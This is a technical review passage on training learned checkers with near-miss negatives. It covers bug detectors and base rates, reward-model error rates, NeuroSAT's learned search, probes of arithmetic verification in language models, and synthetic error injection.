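Habib and Pradel (2019), in *Neural Bug Finding*, trained small recurrent networks to imitate Error Prone, Google's rule-based bug finder for Java. They ran Error Prone on 112 open-source projects and trained one network for each of 20 kinds of warning. One network learned to flag classes that redefine `equals` but not `hashCode`. With equal numbers of buggy and correct methods in the validation set, 98.38% of the network's flags were right and it missed no bugs. With realistic proportions, 590 buggy methods to about 673,000 correct ones, only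 8% were right.

Habib and Pradel found that the network flagged any method that began by defining `equals`. It couldn't have done the real check, which requires the rest of the class, because it was given only the first 50 tokens of a method. Few randomly chosen correct methods begin that way, so the shortcut caused few false alarms on the balanced test.

The change in base rate is enough to explain the whole fall in precision. A precision of 98.38% with nothing missed implies that the network flagged about 1.6% of the correct methods. With that rate and a base rate of 0.09%, the formula above gives an expected precision of about 5%, slightly worse than what Habib and Pradel observed. The network was no more error-prone on realistic data, but it had far more correct code to flag.

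The other networks had similar trouble. These are the medians over all 20 kinds of warning:

| Training data | Validation data | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Balanced | Balanced | 91.12% | 94.12% |
| Balanced | Realistic | 0.46% | 92.78% |
| Balanced, with correct code chosen to resemble the buggy code | Realistic | 0.59% | 80.91% |
| Realistic | Realistic | 70.58% | 31.28% |

Choosing similar-looking correct code is the reverse of making near misses, since it starts from wrong code and looks for correct code close to it. It improved precision for 15 of the 20 warnings, but by far too little to make up for the base rate. Training on realistic proportions raised precision much more but greatly reduced recall, although that training set was also far bigger. For three warnings with 80 or fewer buggy examples, the networks trained this way found no bugs.

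### Two phases of training

He, Beurer-Kellner and Vechev (2022), in *On Distribution Shift in Learning-based Bug Detectors*, separated the effect of the base rate from the effect of the bugs themselves. They studied wrong variables, wrong operators and swapped arguments in Python functions, all bugs that a single small edit can produce. Their detector used CuBERT, a 340-million-parameter language model pretrained on source code.

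He and colleagues first reproduced the usual failure. They trained a detector for wrong variables on equal numbers of correct functions and copies with inserted bugs. The detector was close to perfect when tested on 336 correct functions and 336 inserted bugs. They then replaced the inserted bugs in the test set with 336 real ones from the history of GitHub projects. Precision fell by 7% and recall by 56%, with the proportions still 1 to 1. A base-rate correction could not have helped, because the base rate had not changed. Finally, they raised the number of correct functions to 61,539, and precision dropped to 3%.

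To fix this, He and colleagues trained the detector in two phases. The first used about 150,000 correct functions and the same number of copies, each with one inserted bug. The second used real bugs in realistic proportions, such as 626 wrong-variable bugs among 118,888 correct functions. They kept each project's code entirely in the training data or entirely in the test data, so the detector was never tested on a project it had trained on.

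They compared this with four simpler kinds of training. The counts below follow from their reported precision and recall, and the larger ones are approximate.

| Training | Wrong variable: bugs found (of 336) | Wrong variable: correct functions flagged | Wrong operator: bugs found (of 491) | Wrong operator: correct functions flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Balanced, inserted bugs | 119 | 3,350 | 241 | 2,250 |
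| Realistic, real bugs | 0 | 0 | 127 | 139 |
| Both sets mixed together | 81 | 1,350 | 204 | 1,370 |
| Balanced, then realistic with inserted bugs | 21 | 38 | 29 | 79 |
| Balanced, then realistic with real bugs | 46 | 25 | 216 | 197 |

The fourth row shows the effect of realistic proportions without real bugs. For wrong variables, they nearly eliminated false rejects, but the detector found only 21 bugs instead of 119. Using real bugs in the second phase raised the number of bugs found to 46 and reduced false rejects further. For wrong operators, real bugs raised the number found much more, from 29 to 216.

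A few hundred real bugs were not enough by themselves. Without the first phase, the detector for wrong variables never flagged anything. Mixing the two sets didn't work well either, which He and colleagues attributed to the inserted bugs outnumbering the real ones, by more than 200 to 1 for wrong variables.

He and colleagues' figures for average precision suggest that the second phase does more than make the detector reluctant to flag, which a higher threshold would do without any training. Average precision summarises precision over all thresholds, so it depends only on how the detector ranks the functions, not on the choice of threshold or any correction for the base rate. For wrong variables and wrong operators, it was three to four times higher after two-phase training than after training on inserted bugs alone.

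Another experiment varied the proportions in the second phase while keeping the number of real bugs fixed. Going from one correct function per bug to the full realistic ratio raised average precision from 7.40 to 20.96 for wrong variables and from 19.84 to 39.85 for wrong operators. Part of this gain may come from the many additional correct functions the detector saw, not from the ratio.

In the first phase, He and colleagues added a term to the loss that pushes apart the network's internal representations of a function and its edited copy. The term compares the two directly, which cross-entropy does not. With it, the detector flagged 25 correct functions instead of 32, but found 46 wrong variables instead of 48. This benefit is modest, and much smaller than the effect of the second phase.

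Two-phase training did not make the detectors good at finding bugs. The detector for wrong variables still missed 86% of those bugs. The detector for swapped arguments found only 14 of 246, with 5 false rejects, and its average precision was not clearly better than after simpler training. He and colleagues also ran the detectors on current versions of other open-source projects and inspected 100 warnings of each kind. Of the wrong-variable warnings, 50 were real bugs and 10 were minor problems such as unused variables, in line with the test results. Of the wrong-operator warnings, only 6 were bugs and 80 concerned coding style, because the real bugs in the second phase had included such cases. Of the swapped-argument warnings, 80 were mistaken, although precision on the test set had been 74%.

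These models are small and old, so a modern language model might lose less recall on real bugs, but the base-rate arithmetic is the same for any model. More recent evidence suggests that a checker's error rates change with the answers it sees. Gupta and Joshi note that nearly all published rates come from a fixed set of answers, while in reinforcement learning the answers change as the model improves. They cite a verifier that rejected 0.6% of correct answers to the easiest quarter of problems and 49.0% of correct answers to the hardest quarter. A developer who corrects only for the larger number of wrong answers on hard problems would miss this rise in wrongly rejected answers.

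### The shares that developers have chosen

It is common to edit half of the examples, and He and colleagues did so in their first phase. Two explicit reasons for choosing a particular share appear in work on factual errors in machine-written summaries, and they lead to different numbers.

Cao, Dong and colleagues (2020), in *Factual Error Correction for Abstractive Summarization Models*, trained a model to correct summaries of news articles. They replaced a name, number, date or pronoun in 30% of their 287,227 training summaries, because an earlier study had estimated that about 30% of machine-written summaries contain factual errors. Lee, Park and colleagues (2022), in *Factual Error Correction for Abstractive Summaries Using Entity Retrieval*, replaced one name or other entity in 50% of their summaries and left the rest unchanged because many real summaries are correct.

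Both teams thus had realistic proportions in mind, but they tested on the same 503 summaries from real systems, of which only 62 (12%) were wrong. The right share of wrong summaries depends on which systems write the summaries, and a developer may not know it in advance.

Matching the share would not have solved the larger problem. The system that Cao and colleagues trained detected 95% of inserted errors, if any change counts as a verdict of "wrong", but it changed only 19 of the 62 summaries that were really wrong, along with 39 of the 441 correct ones. Lee and colleagues' system handled 91% of an artificial test set correctly but edited only 9 of the same 62 summaries. Recall doesn't depend on the base rate, so the poor recall on real errors must have another cause, most likely that real errors differ from inserted ones. *Annotating and Modeling Fine-grained Factuality in Summarization*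 (2021) compared the two directly and found a significant mismatch.

Neither team tested more than one share of wrong answers, and their systems differ too much in other ways to show whether 30% or 50% is better. A 50% share allows each correct answer to be paired with one edited wrong version, so the features the two have in common don't help predict the label. If the developer later learns the base rate of wrong answers, they can adjust for it with a correction or a second phase of training.

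### Why one error rate is not enough

The two error rates of the reward model AceMath-7B-RM differ greatly. In *Noise-corrected GRPO*, El Mansouri, Izzati and colleagues (2025) measured its errors to correct the rewards they trained with. They set aside 20% of the GSM8K training problems (about 1,494) and changed numbers in half of the correct answers, which left 747 correct answers and 747 corrupted ones. They did the same with two other reward models, one of them on programs to which they had added bugs.

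| Reward model | Task | False accepts | False rejects | Balanced accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AceMath-7B-RM | mathematics | 2.0% | 39.2% | 79% |
| Llama3.1-8B-ORM-Mistral-Data | mathematics | 21.6% | 32.4% | 73% |
| RM-Mistral-7B | code | 53% | 23.3% | 62% |

AceMath-7B-RM accepts 2.0% of wrong answers and rejects 39.2% of correct ones. Either figure alone would be misleading, because how useful AceMath-7B-RM is depends on the task. If 90% of a model's answers are wrong, about 23% of those that AceMath-7B-RM accepts are wrong, compared with 74% for the other mathematics model. If 2% of answers are wrong, it would be almost useless for flagging mistakes, since only 5% of its flags would be right. Both error rates also depend on the threshold El Mansouri and colleagues use to convert reward models' continuous scores to yes or no. A lower threshold would accept more correct answers along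 with more wrong ones.

The two error rates together did not predict which reward model would give better training results. If a reward model's errors are random, the average reward is higher for correct answers than for wrong ones by 1 − a − r. This difference is 0.59 for AceMath-7B-RM and 0.46 for the other mathematics model, so AceMath-7B-RM should give the stronger training signal. But training on its rewards gave worse results in all three comparisons without any correction. Llama-3.2-1B reached 52.5% on GSM8K with AceMath-7B-RM and 64.0% with the other model. Qwen3-0.6B reached 70.9% with AceMath-7B-RM and 72.6% with the other model under one training method, and 72.4% and 76.5% under another.

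The most likely explanation is that the rates were measured on the wrong kind of mistake. Changing a number in a worked solution often leaves two lines that contradict each other, and AceMath-7B-RM may accept far more than 2% of the mistakes that models make unprompted. Its errors may also not be random. For example, most of the correct answers it rejects may be written in a particular style.

El Mansouri and colleagues got better results by correcting the rewards for the measured rates. With AceMath-7B-RM, the correction raised Llama-3.2-1B from 52.5% to 59.2%. But this doesn't confirm the two rates separately, because the training method subtracts the group's average reward. The correction therefore only divides every reward difference by 1 − a − r, and any two rates with the same sum would have had the same effect.

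Even when the false-accept and false-reject rates have the same sum, the split between them can matter. Gupta and Joshi cite an experiment by Rad and colleagues, who trained a model to write code and randomly flipped some of its rewards, keeping the sum of the two rates at 0.7. The model scored 16.0 when most of the errors were false rejects and 14.6 when most were false accepts, compared with 20.8 without noise.

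## Finding out what the trained checker computes

A checker's error rates don't show how it reaches its verdicts, since a checker that only compares checksums can score almost perfectly on one-digit edits. To find out whether it uses a shortcut like this or does the calculation, researchers need test cases on which the two methods would give different verdicts, or a way to examine the network's internal state.

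### What each test can show

The easiest test is to leave some kinds of edit out of training and use them only for testing. If a checker trained on replaced digits had learned to cast out nines, it would fail a test on swapped digits, but a checker that had learned another shortcut, using remainders modulo 11, would pass. Testing on a withheld kind of edit exposes only the shortcuts that fail to detect it, so developers should withhold the kinds that likely shortcuts would miss.

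A checker can also improve on one kind of negative just by rejecting more answers. *Where Does Proposal Selection Fail?* (2026) studies a checker that judges whether an object described in words is present in a photo. After training on swapped descriptions, it correctly rejected 64.6% of the descriptions in another dataset that matched nothing in the photo. Adding that dataset's own kind of negative to the training data raised this to 82.1%. The paper attributes the gain to a shift towards rejection, because the checker had not got better at ranking present objects above absent ones. A test on withheld edits should therefore also measure how often the checker scores a correct answer above a wrong one.

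Another test uses larger problems than those in training. A checker that has memorised patterns in seven-digit products should fail on twelve-digit ones. But a checker could pass without multiplying, by casting out nines, which works at any length. A network can also learn a sound method that breaks down on long inputs, so failing doesn't prove that the checker uses a shortcut.

Testing the checker on a different family of problems is usually more demanding, but the two families should have little in common. Casting out nines works for addition as well as multiplication, so a test on sums might not reveal that a checker trained on products relies on it.

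Inspection means examining the network's activations, the numbers it computes between input and output. A probe is a small model trained to read some quantity, such as the correct product, from these activations. If it succeeds, the information is present, but the network may not use it. In activation patching, a researcher saves one component's activations while the network processes one input, then inserts them while it processes another. If the verdict changes, the component influences it. *Decodable but Not Faithful* (2026) calls such interventions stronger tests than probes because they test for influence.

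For some small networks, researchers can go further and search for inputs on which the network fails. *What Accuracy Hides In Learned Transformer Programs* (2026) uses transformers with a restricted design. Unlike ordinary language models, they can be converted into readable Python code. A formal verifier then searches for inputs on which the code gives a wrong answer, and running the code confirms each one.

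### NeuroSAT

The best evidence that near misses can lead a network to compute something comes from logic. In *Learning a SAT Solver from Single-Bit Supervision*, Selsam, Lamm and colleagues (2018) trained a network called NeuroSAT to judge whether formulas are satisfiable. A formula here is a list of clauses, each joining literals with "or". It is satisfiable if its variables can be assigned true or false so that every clause contains at least one true literal. Checking a given assignment is easy, but no known method quickly finds a satisfying assignment for every satisfiable formula.

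The clauses (a or b) and (not a or b) together force b to be true, and (not b or c) then forces c to be true. Adding (not b or not c) to these three clauses makes the formula unsatisfiable. Negating the first literal of the added clause gives (b or not c), which makes the formula satisfiable again.

Selsam and colleagues made all their training pairs this way. Their program added random clauses until a conventional solver found the formula unsatisfiable. Any assignment that satisfies the earlier clauses must make every literal in the last clause false, so negating any one of those literals produces a satisfiable twin. With 40 variables, a formula had almost 200 clauses and about a thousand literals, and the twins differed in only one literal. Crude statistics such as the number of clauses were the same for both.

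NeuroSAT represents a formula as a graph that links each literal to the clauses containing it. Every literal and clause has a vector of 128 numbers. In each iteration, the network updates each clause's vector using the vectors of its literals, then updates each literal's vector using the vectors of its clauses and its negation. At the end, the network converts each literal's vector into a number, called a vote, and averages the votes to get a verdict. Because this design ignores the order of the clauses, the network can't use the fact that the edit is always in the last clause.

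NeuroSAT was trained on millions of formulas with 10 to 40 variables, with 26 iterations per formula. The only label for each formula was whether it was satisfiable. On new formulas with 40 variables, NeuroSAT was right 85% of the time, including 96% of the time on unsatisfiable formulas and 73% on satisfiable ones. If the claim to be checked is "this formula is satisfiable", it falsely accepts 4% of unsatisfiable formulas and falsely rejects 27% of satisfiable ones.

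The votes suggest how NeuroSAT reaches its verdicts. They start as weak votes for "unsatisfiable". On satisfiable formulas that NeuroSAT judges correctly, nearly all the votes suddenly change to a strong "satisfiable" and stay there. On the other formulas, the votes remain weak for as long as the network runs.

When the votes change, the vectors of the literals separate into two clusters. Selsam and colleagues made the literals in one cluster true and those in the other false, then tried the reverse. One of the two assignments was a solution for 70% of the satisfiable test formulas, nearly as many as the 73% that NeuroSAT had judged correctly. By a rough calculation, a random assignment would satisfy all 200 clauses less than once in a million tries. The network had therefore found the solutions itself, though no training label contained one.

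NeuroSAT also solved some larger problems, and it solved more of them when it ran for longer. It solved under 10% of satisfiable formulas with 200 variables when it ran for the same number of iterations as in training, and 25% when it ran for four times as many. Extra iterations should help a search, but not a fixed set of memorised patterns.

To test NeuroSAT on other families of formulas, Selsam and colleagues generated 600 small graphs and translated four kinds of graph problem into formulas, including graph colouring, which asks whether k colours are enough to give every pair of linked nodes different colours. The formulas had more than two and a half times as many clauses as the 40-variable formulas. Of the 7,200 formulas, 4,888 were satisfiable, and NeuroSAT found solutions to 85% of those in 512 iterations. Survey propagation, a hand-designed method that also passes messages between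 literals and clauses, solved none of them by itself.

This is strong evidence that NeuroSAT searches for solutions. But the graph test left out the 2,312 unsatisfiable formulas, so it doesn't show how often NeuroSAT would accept a graph problem that has no solution.

Near misses were not enough to make every network learn. Selsam and colleagues also trained an LSTM on these formulas and couldn't get its accuracy above 50%, even on the training set. NeuroSAT's architecture has some facts about logic built in, such as that renaming variables or reordering clauses never affects satisfiability. The paper doesn't compare training on pairs with training on unpaired formulas, so we don't know how much the near misses contributed.

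### NeuroUNSAT

Selsam and colleagues then trained the same architecture on different pairs and got a network that did something else, which they call NeuroUNSAT. Every unsatisfiable formula in its training data contained one of three small contradictions of three to nine clauses. An example of a three-clause contradiction is (a), (b) and (not a or not b), where the first two clauses require a and b to be true and the third forbids them from both being true.

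To make each pair, they took a contradiction and negated one literal to remove the conflict. They added random clauses until the formula became unsatisfiable, then negated a literal in the last clause to make it satisfiable. Restoring the original literal in the contradiction gave the unsatisfiable twin. The twins again differed in a single literal, but this time that literal was always in one of three known patterns.

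NeuroUNSAT scored 100% on the test set. Its votes became strongly "unsatisfiable" when a contradiction was present, and the vectors of the literals in the contradiction formed their own cluster 98% of the time. Selsam and colleagues conclude that it had learned to recognise the three patterns. They don't expect it to work on other contradictions, although they didn't test this.

NeuroUNSAT thus scored 15 points higher than NeuroSAT while doing something much shallower. The limit on checkers that read only part of an answer doesn't apply here, because a few clauses in a familiar arrangement are enough to determine the label. Recognising a contradiction proves that a formula is unsatisfiable, but a formula with none of the three particular contradictions may still be unsatisfiable.

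A developer could make the same mistake with worked solutions by inserting errors from a short list. If thousands of negatives contain the same false rule about cosines, a checker can learn to look for that rule. The developer could detect this by leaving one false rule out of the training data and then testing the checker on it. For NeuroUNSAT, this would mean training on two of the contradictions and testing on the third.

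The labels also affect what the network learns to compute. In another experiment, Selsam and colleagues trained the architecture to predict, for each literal, whether some satisfying assignment makes it true. This network gave reasonable predictions within a few iterations and showed no sudden change like NeuroSAT's.

### How NeuroSAT searches

In *Concept Learning in the Wild* (2024), Shoham, Cohen and colleagues worked out much of what NeuroSAT does between the first iteration and the solution. They ran it for 500 iterations on satisfiable formulas with 500 to 2,000 variables and three literals per clause. Two directions accounted for about 98% of the variation in NeuroSAT's vectors, which made the vectors fairly easy to interpret.

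After one iteration, the vectors encode a majority vote, in which a variable is true if it appears at least as often without "not" as with it. The network then tracks each variable's support, the number of clauses that this variable alone satisfies and that flipping it would therefore break. From about the thirtieth iteration, NeuroSAT changes fewer than two variables per iteration on average, mostly ones with little support. This resembles WalkSAT, a standard hand-designed method that repeatedly picks an unsatisfied clause and flips one of its variables.

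The network encodes support less accurately in runs that fail, which suggests that support matters to the search. On the harder random formulas, 76% of variables with a support of 1 had vectors in the expected range in successful runs, compared with 60% in failed runs that ended close to a solution and 43% in those that ended far from one.

Shoham and colleagues also tested the effect of adding a single clause. They took formulas with 1,000 variables and 15,000 clauses and found variables that have the same value in every solution. Adding a clause that contradicted the values of three of these variables made the formula unsatisfiable, and the vectors of those three moved to the region for zero support. When the added clause involved three other variables, the formula stayed satisfiable and nothing similar happened. They judged these results by eye from 100 plots.

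Support was also useful outside the network. Shoham and colleagues changed WalkSAT to flip a variable with a support of 0 two thirds of the time and one with a support of 1 otherwise, and it reached solutions about 1.5 times faster. They also trained a simpler network with 91% fewer weights to imitate NeuroSAT's vectors. In their appendix, this network solved 23% of random formulas with 4.2 clauses per variable, compared with 58% for NeuroSAT, although they describe the two networks' accuracy as identical.

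They present their reconstruction as the guiding principles of NeuroSAT, not an exact copy. It doesn't explain the first 30 iterations, when the network flips dozens of variables at a time. NeuroSAT still needed fewer steps than the improved WalkSAT. Most of the evidence is correlational, because they didn't alter the encoded support inside the network to see whether the search changed.

### Computing a sum without using it to check

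A language model can calculate the right result and still accept a wrong one. In *The Validation Gap*, Bertolazzi, Mondorf and colleagues (2025) gave four small models short word problems with worked solutions, such as "5 + 8 = 13. Thus, Jane has 13 apples." They replaced the sum, the final answer or both with another number from 10 to 19, so each replacement changed one digit. The models had to classify each solution as valid or invalid.

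A model got credit for a pair only if it accepted the correct solution and rejected the edited one. These are the results for three of the models:

| Where the error is | Edited solution | Qwen2.5-1.5B | Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | Phi-3-Mini |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sum only | 5 + 8 = 16, so 13 apples | 61% | 99% | 90% |
| Final answer only | 5 + 8 = 13, so 16 apples | 59% | 99% | 89% |
| Both | 5 + 8 = 16, so 16 apples | 12% | 3% | 41% |

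The fourth model, Llama-3.2-3B, scored 88% and 86% on the single errors and did worse than Phi-3-Mini on the repeated ones. When asked to complete the sums, all four models gave the right result every time.

The models were mostly checking whether the sum matched the final answer. Bertolazzi and colleagues traced this to certain attention heads, components that move information between positions in the text. In these "consistency heads", attention between the digits of the sum and those of the final answer is high when the digits agree. A developer teaches a checker the same matching shortcut by editing one line of a worked solution and leaving the later lines unchanged.

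Patching confirmed that these heads can control the verdict. In Qwen2.5-1.5B, Bertolazzi and colleagues replaced the attention patterns of six consistency heads during a repeated error with patterns from a solution where only the sum was wrong. Accuracy on repeated errors rose markedly, and the other models showed similar gains. However, the experiment may exaggerate the heads' normal influence, because the researchers multiplied the inserted patterns by more than 3.

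Probes suggest that the models didn't use their own results because those results became available too late. A language model processes text in a series of layers, and these models compared digits in the middle ones. In most of the models, probes could read the correct sum only from later layers. Phi-3-Mini was the only model in which probes had much success in the middle layers. It also caught the most repeated errors, which fits this explanation.

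To make the result available earlier, Bertolazzi and colleagues then took Qwen2.5-1.5B's layer 22 activations at the first digit of the stated sum and added them to layer 1 at the second digit. Accuracy on repeated errors, which had been 12%, improved by around 81%, presumably meaning percentage points. Accuracy when only the sum was wrong didn't fall much. The model therefore had the information it needed to catch these errors, but too late to use it.

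This is another reason to expect a checker to do better if it writes out its working, because the written result goes back through the early layers as text. Bertolazzi and colleagues didn't test whether writing out the working helps. Their models were small ones from 2024, and adding two one-digit numbers is a very simple task, so larger models may not have the same weakness.

### Reading errors from activations

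Probes can also detect errors that a model is about to make. In *Probing for Arithmetic Errors in Language Models*, Sun, Stolfo and Sachan (2025) gave 800 additions of three-digit numbers to Gemma 2 2B, which got half of them wrong. They recorded the model's activations at the equals sign, just before the answer, and trained one set of probes to predict the first digit of the model's answer and another to predict the first digit of the correct sum. The better probes were right more than 90% of the time for both digits.

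This could have happened because the probes did the addition themselves. To test that, Sun and colleagues trained probes on layer 5, where the probes could read each digit of the two numbers being added with 88% to 100% accuracy. But probes could predict the correct sum reliably only in much later layers, so access to the inputs wasn't enough. Sun and colleagues think the probes are more likely refining partial, noisy information about the right answer than reading a clean copy of it from the model.

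A disagreement between the two predictions suggests that the model's answer is wrong, so comparing them gives an error detector. Most of the detectors Sun and colleagues tried were over 90% accurate on a balanced set. Detectors trained on plain additions were about 85% accurate, without further training, on steps of worked solutions to GSM8K problems that needed only addition. This is a modest test of another problem family, because the model still wrote each step as an equation.

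Detecting the errors was easier than fixing them. One detector flagged 178 wrong steps and 22 correct ones. Asking the model to redo each flagged step corrected at most 21 of the wrong ones (11.8%). With most wordings of the request, all 22 correct steps stayed correct.

Likewise, *Reasoning Models Know When They're Right* (2025) reports that reasoning models' activations encode whether an answer is correct, but that the models don't use this information efficiently. In *The Geometry of Self-Verification in a Task-Specific Reasoning Model*, Lee, Sun and colleagues (2025) provide evidence about what a model does use. They trained a model on CountDown, a puzzle in which the player combines given numbers to reach a target, and found that disabling as few as three attention heads could stop it from verifying its own answers.

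### Looking inside checkers trained on near misses

Bertolazzi and colleagues used near misses only to test existing models, and Sun and colleagues trained their probes on Gemma's own errors. Their results show that a model can compute a result without using it in a verdict. Neither group trained a language model on near misses, so their results don't show whether such training would change this.

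A limited search found no 2026 studies that inspect checkers trained on near misses. *The Hidden Bias of Process Reward Models* (2026) examines the outputs of current step checkers and finds that they often give high scores to wrong steps that look plausible. It attributes this partly to training data in which correct steps outnumber wrong ones. This is a reason to expect the step checkers to rely on shortcuts, but it doesn't show what they compute.

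Bertolazzi and colleagues' set-up would suit the missing experiment. A researcher could train one copy of a model on solutions where only the sum is wrong and another on solutions where the error carries through to the answer. If training on the second kind teaches the model to use its own result, probes should find the correct sum before the comparison, or the comparison should move to a later layer. Patching in the activations for a different sum should then change the verdict. The tests should also include multiplication or longer sums, because a model could memorise all one-digit additions.

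Some inspection tools may be unreliable for this purpose. *The Misery of Mechanistic Interpretability* (Ladner and Althoff, 2026) studied replacement networks, which researchers train to imitate a model's layers using features that people can interpret. In five families of language models, changes to the input that barely affected its meaning could change which features were dominant. A near miss is also a small change to the input, so different features for a correct answer and its near miss wouldn't prove that the checker had found the error. A researcher would also need to compare the correct answer with a hard positive made by an equally small edit.

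## Testing on errors that models and programmers really make

A test on edited answers measures how well a checker detects edits, but the checker's users need it to catch natural errors, the ones that models and programmers make without being asked to. It is therefore more useful to train a checker on inserted errors and test it on natural ones. This experiment also needs a comparison in which the same model trains on equally many examples with another kind of negative and takes the same test.

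Without the comparison, the result is hard to interpret. Suppose a checker catches 95% of inserted errors and 60% of natural ones. The lower score doesn't necessarily mean the training data failed. Natural errors may be harder to catch whatever the checker trained on, and random negatives might have led to only 40%. An improvement can also be misleading if, for example, training on inserted errors raises a model's score on natural errors from 5% to 20%, because the model may have learned little more than how to give a verdict. Few studies make the full comparison, although He and colleagues came close with their bug detectors.

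### Swapped names in summaries

In 2019, Kryściński and colleagues trained FactCC, a checker that judges whether a news article supports a sentence summarising it. To make incorrect sentences for training, a program swapped a name, number or pronoun, or added a negation. For example, "its new iPad" might become "its new iPhone" or "her new iPad". The program also paraphrased correct sentences by translating them into another language and back.

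In *Annotating and Modeling Fine-grained Factuality in Summarization*, Goyal and Durrett compared edits like these with real errors, which they first sorted by hand. On XSum, a dataset that pairs each BBC article with a one-sentence summary, 60% of the errors made by the summarising model BART added content from outside the article, such as a press conference that the article never mentions.

Only 14% of summaries of CNN and Daily Mail articles contained an error, and most of the errors came from shortening or merging sentences. In one summary, two boys were in critical condition "at the U.S. Virgin Islands", when they were actually in hospital after a trip there. A program that swaps one name for another is unlikely to produce either kind of error.

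Goyal and Durrett then trained three checkers on about 50,000 edited and unedited summaries from each dataset. The first judges the summary as a whole. The second judges each grammatical link between two words and rejects the summary if the article doesn't support every link. The third also judges links, but was trained with only one label per summary. The scores for real errors are balanced accuracies, so guessing scores 50%.

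| Checker | CNN/Daily Mail: inserted errors | CNN/Daily Mail: real errors | XSum: inserted errors | XSum: real errors | XSum: real errors, after training on human labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whole summary | 96.4% | 72.3% | 96.1% | 50.9% | 65.6% |
| Word links | 95.4% | 76.7% | 94.3% | 51.2% | 78.7% |
| Word links, one label per summary | 94.8% | 75.2% | 95.3% | 53.6% | 70.9% |

The last two columns compare the same models on the same 500 test summaries, with only the training data changed, a comparison most studies lack. On XSum, training on edits was almost useless. Training on 2,000 real summaries in which people had marked the unsupported words worked much better, with about a twenty-fifth as much data. Word-level labels can't explain the whole difference, because the edited data also showed which words were wrong.

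Generating the errors with a model did not solve the problem. Goyal and Durrett also used the tenth-best output of a paraphrasing model as a wrong summary, expecting its mistakes to resemble a summariser's. Checkers trained on these summaries scored between 51.6% and 54.2% on real XSum errors.

Real errors had limits as training data too. The best checker trained on XSum's human labels scored only 55.9% on CNN/Daily Mail, where a checker trained on edits had scored 76.7%. Within XSum, however, checkers trained on the labels also worked on summaries from models they hadn't seen. For each of four summarisers, leaving its summaries out of the training data changed accuracy by less than three points. Training on the same kind of task apparently matters more than training on mistakes from the same model.

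Accuracy on inserted errors was also a poor guide to when to stop training. On CNN/Daily Mail, accuracy on held-out inserted errors rose steadily while accuracy on real errors moved up and down. A developer who saves the version that scores best on inserted errors may therefore be choosing almost at random.

FactCC's swaps are now mainly of historical interest. Goyal and Durrett replaced them with labelled output from real summarisers. More recent work that still edits claims, such as that of Dhole and colleagues (2025), uses a language model to make the edits instead of a fixed list of swaps.

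### More plausible bugs in programs

A less drastic remedy is to keep the single edit but choose a more realistic replacement. *DeepMutants* (Richter and Wehrheim, 2021) does this for bugs that a programmer can fix by replacing one token. In one real Java bug, the programmer wrote the variable `p1` where `p2` was needed. Replacing `p2` with a random variable would reproduce this bug less than 15% of the time. More often, it would insert a variable like `d1`, whose wrong type makes the error easy to spot.

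Richter and Wehrheim hide a randomly chosen token and fill the gap using a masked language model, which is trained to restore hidden tokens from the surrounding text. The model gives a probability for each possible replacement, and the program then draws one from those allowed for that type of bug. The language model and the bug detector train together on a stream of code, half of it edited. The early edits are nearly random and become harder to spot as the language model improves.

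Richter and Wehrheim report that these edits resemble real bugs more closely than random edits do, and that detectors trained on them perform better on both real code and artificial tests. Both kinds of training use one-token edits, so the result supports choosing replacements carefully but does not show that one-token edits are better than other negatives.

The method has two weaknesses. The language model learns what correct code looks like, so it suggests plausible tokens, which aren't necessarily the ones programmers type by mistake. Plausible replacements are also more likely to be harmless. For example, replacing `i < n` with `i != n` is harmless in a loop that counts up from 0 in steps of one.

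### Copying a model's own mistakes

Wu, Kapur and colleagues (2025), in *Synthetic Error Injection Fails to Elicit Self-Correction In Language Models*, tried to teach models to notice and correct errors while writing a solution. To make the training errors realistic, they studied a model's mistakes and wrote a program that reproduced them, but they still got poor results on the model's real mistakes. Their tasks were four-digit multiplication with the working written out and Sudoku on a 4 × 4 grid.

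The experiment used two copies of each of three small models: Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, gemma-3-1B and Llama-3.2-1B. One copy was trained only on correct solutions. For the other, 20% of the solutions contained one to four inserted errors, each followed by the words "Ah! I made a mistake" and the correct step. In the paper's example, 1234 × 5678, the solution first gives 9,872 + 86,380 as 106,252, then corrects it to 96,252. The training loss excluded the wrong steps, so the model learned to respond to errors without learning to make them.

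Wu and colleagues chose the kinds of arithmetic error by reading mistakes that Qwen2.5 and a fourth model had made. They then adjusted how often each kind appeared to get the best final accuracy from the fourth model.

| Inserted error | Share on additions | Share on other steps |
|---|---|---|
| Add or drop a carry where a column totals 9 or 10 | 50% | 0% |
| Add a random number from −10 to 10 | 2.5% | 5% |
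| Add a random number from −100 to 100 | 2.5% | 5% |
| Replace one digit with any other | 12.5% | 25% |
| Replace one digit with another at most 2 away | 12.5% | 25% |
| Replace two neighbouring digits | 20% | 40% |

To check whether the program's errors matched those that models really make, the researchers collected 100 incorrect multiplication solutions from a copy of each model trained on correct solutions. For each solution, the program generated 10,000 errors at the step where the model had gone wrong. At least one of these was identical to the model's error in 95.3% of cases for Qwen2.5, 99.0% for gemma-3 and 96.0% for Llama-3.2. The researchers didn't run this check for Sudoku.

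For the main test, Wu and colleagues cut a solution off just after its first error and had the model trained on errors continue it. They counted the error as recognised if the next step was the admission of a mistake, and as corrected if the step after that was right. The natural errors came from the copy trained only on correct solutions.

| Model and task | Inserted errors recognised | Natural errors recognised |
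|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5, multiplication | 100% | 78% |
| gemma-3, multiplication | 83% | 20% |
| Qwen2.5, Sudoku | 94% | 8% |

The models' ability to correct errors fell further than their ability to recognize them. On multiplication, Qwen2.5 corrected 99% of inserted errors but 40% of natural ones. Sampling the models' output more randomly, instead of always taking the most likely token, did not close the gap.

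The training also did little to improve the final answers. Accuracy on multiplication rose by less than five percentage points for every model. On Sudoku, it rose by about ten points for Qwen2.5 and Llama-3.2 and not at all for gemma-3.

### Why coverage was not enough

Even a crude error generator could achieve coverage of over 95%, so high coverage mostly shows that the models' errors were small changes to the right number. A seven-digit sum has six pairs of neighbouring digits, and there are 100 ways to fill each pair. On an addition, Wu and colleagues' program therefore produces any particular two-digit error at least once every 3,000 tries on average, and 10,000 tries will include it about 96% of the time.

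They also measured how often the program gave the model's exact error a probability above 15%, which is more informative. This happened in 70% of cases for Qwen2.5 and 30% for gemma-3. Only the carry rule can give that much probability to a single wrong number. For example, in 9,872 + 86,380, the leading column is the only one that totals 9 or 10, so at least half of all errors the program inserts there give 106,252. Most of Qwen2.5's natural errors must have been carry slips of a kind common in its training.

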